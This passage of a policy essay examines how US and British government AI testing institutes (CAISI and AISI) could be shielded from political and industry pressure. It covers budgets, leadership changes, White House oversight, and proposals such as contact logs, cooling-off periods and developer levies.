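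CAISI is easy to control partly because it is small. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. Sexton estimated CAISI's budget at $15 million, which is still far below AISI's. An institute of that size depends on other agencies for expertise and on developers for computing power, and it has few allies if the White House decides to reorganise it.

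It also had unstable leadership in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him within days. Accounts differ on how this happened. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that this happened after the White House realised Burns had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

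The administration may have been worried about an ordinary conflict of interest, since Burns, as director, would have supervised tests of models from Anthropic, a recent employer. But the administration was also in a bitter dispute with the company. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that talks over military use of Anthropic's models had broken down earlier that year, and that the government had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The government could have addressed a conflict of interest by keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic, but the reports don't mention any such offer.

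Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none in November. Raman ran both NIST and its AI centre during a summer of serious AI incidents.

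Meanwhile, the White House was becoming more involved. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. According to The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage CAISI. On 8 November the Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

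The two reports support each other, although neither names its sources. The Information's source was a current White House official with no obvious reason to invent the plan. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, so it is unclear how many people the arrangement covers or whether it is in writing.

The White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had prompted the move by showing that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This is plausible, because an evaluator that learns of decisions late can't do much to inform them, and several offices were competing for control of AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash in June between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

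Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience gives this some support. AISI grew out of a taskforce that had £100 million in funding and a chair who reported directly to the prime minister. Political attention also helped AISI in October 2026, when the AI minister lobbied Washington to let developers share their models with the institute again.

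But Cairncross reportedly helped to impose the halt on CAISI's public reports, and his office reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI, which makes him an awkward supervisor for an evaluator. Staff may find it hard to deliver a result that undermines their supervisor's policy. Critics told the Associated Press that findings could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry. No one has published evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing because CAISI no longer publishes reports on American models.

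An informal arrangement makes this worse because Congress can't easily tell who is responsible for what. The concern extends to the president's own party. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in June to let CAISI continue its mission alongside the National Security Agency, and described its staff as a trusted resource for American developers.

British ministers have similar power over AISI, which is part of their department and has no legal independence. They also want investment and public services from the companies that AISI tests. There is no public sign that they have suppressed a finding, and AISI has kept publishing critical ones, but its freedom to do so depends on the restraint of the ministers in office.

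### Separating advisers from assessors

The Ombudsman's first remedy would suit AI institutes, which both help developers fix safeguards and judge their strength. AISI was partly assessing the results of its own advice when it judged in 2025 that OpenAI's biological safeguards had improved.

An institute could give the final test before release to people who hadn't worked on the earlier rounds. However, new testers would need time to learn the system, and they often have only a few days. AISI could probably afford a second team for the most dangerous models. CAISI couldn't on its present budget, but the two institutes could check each other's work.

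Separating teams inside an institute doesn't protect it from the minister or White House official above both teams. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using outside assessors. The proposal addresses the role of the National Security Agency's director, who under the executive order both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres do research for the government under long-term contracts. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

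The centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with cyber security, and they don't take money from the developers they would assess, so they are a better defence against capture by industry than private auditors whom developers choose and pay. They are a weaker defence against political control, because the Defense Department funds them and they would be checking the National Security Agency, which is part of that department. The federation accepts that an extra step would take time and resources. The whole review can last at most 30 days, so even a week would matter.

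The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Publishing them would cost little and make it harder for officials to favour or punish a company without explanation.

### Contact logs and cooling-off periods

A contact log would be the easiest protection to adopt. It would record the date, participants and subject of each meeting or call about an unreleased model. Informal contacts need to be included because, in the Aduhelm case, the FDA had detailed rules for formal meetings and still lost track of the rest. The log should also cover contacts with politicians. If it had existed in June 2026, Congress could have seen who called whom before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline. Institutes could publish the entries after a model's release, when the entries would no longer reveal the company's plans. People could still avoid the log by meeting elsewhere, but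 they would be breaking a rule, and a witness could report them.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before working or lobbying for a company they dealt with in government. Current rules mostly restrict lobbying. American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they worked on, and bars senior ones from lobbying their old department for a year. A former evaluator can still join a developer immediately and advise it privately on how the government tests models. When Sunak joined Anthropic and Microsoft, the British watchdog that reviews former ministers' jobs also made it a condition that he not lobby the government for them.

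A long ban on evaluators joining AI developers would have serious drawbacks. At the rate Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and 4.6, a developer would release about five new models in a year, so a tester's knowledge would be badly out of date after a one-year ban. Companies also pay far more than governments, and good candidates might not accept a public job that barred them from industry work afterwards. A better rule would require evaluators to tell their institute as soon as they discuss a job with a developer, and to stop working on that developer's models. A paid break of three to six months before joining a developer would suit the few people who know an institute's unpublished tests.

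### Legal access and secure funding

A legal right to test models would remove the strongest pressure on evaluators, because a developer could no longer punish criticism by withholding its next model. Neither institute can create that right for itself, and a law that created it would have to say who can use it. If the power belonged to a minister or the White House, officials could use it against companies they disliked. A narrower power held by the institute, with a right of appeal, would carry less risk.

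Secure funding would help evaluators resist influence from both companies and politicians. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary, calls on the government to rebuild its own expertise. This fits Cuéllar's finding that agencies with their own scientific expertise were more independent. But expert staff won't join an institute that may lose its budget or director within months, so a grant fixed for several years would be worth more than a larger one that officials could cancel at any time.

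Developers could fund CAISI through a levy. If six large companies each paid $15 million a year, it would get $90 million a year, slightly more than AISI has. The FDA's experience suggests that Congress should set the amount itself and not let companies negotiate testing deadlines in return. The levy should also be compulsory, so that companies can't threaten to stop paying.

Protecting the director is harder. Congress could create a fixed term, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress couldn't shield the sole head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. CAISI's director is a more junior official, so the ruling may not apply, but a president could test whether it does. A duty to publish might last longer than protections for the director. Congress could require CAISI to release its main findings within, say, 30 days of a model's launch. The White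 House could still withhold a finding, but only if a named official explained in writing to the relevant committees why it had to stay secret.

Several evaluators are also harder to control than one. Moss and Carpenter describe an argument from game theory that dividing oversight among several regulators makes collusion harder, because a company has to win over all of them. They add that in complex fields this can spread scarce expertise too thinly. When AISI and CAISI test the same model separately, a developer or politician who wants to hide a problem has to influence two governments. That protection depends on both institutes getting the model, so the White House's request to withhold models from AISI put it at risk, along with British access.
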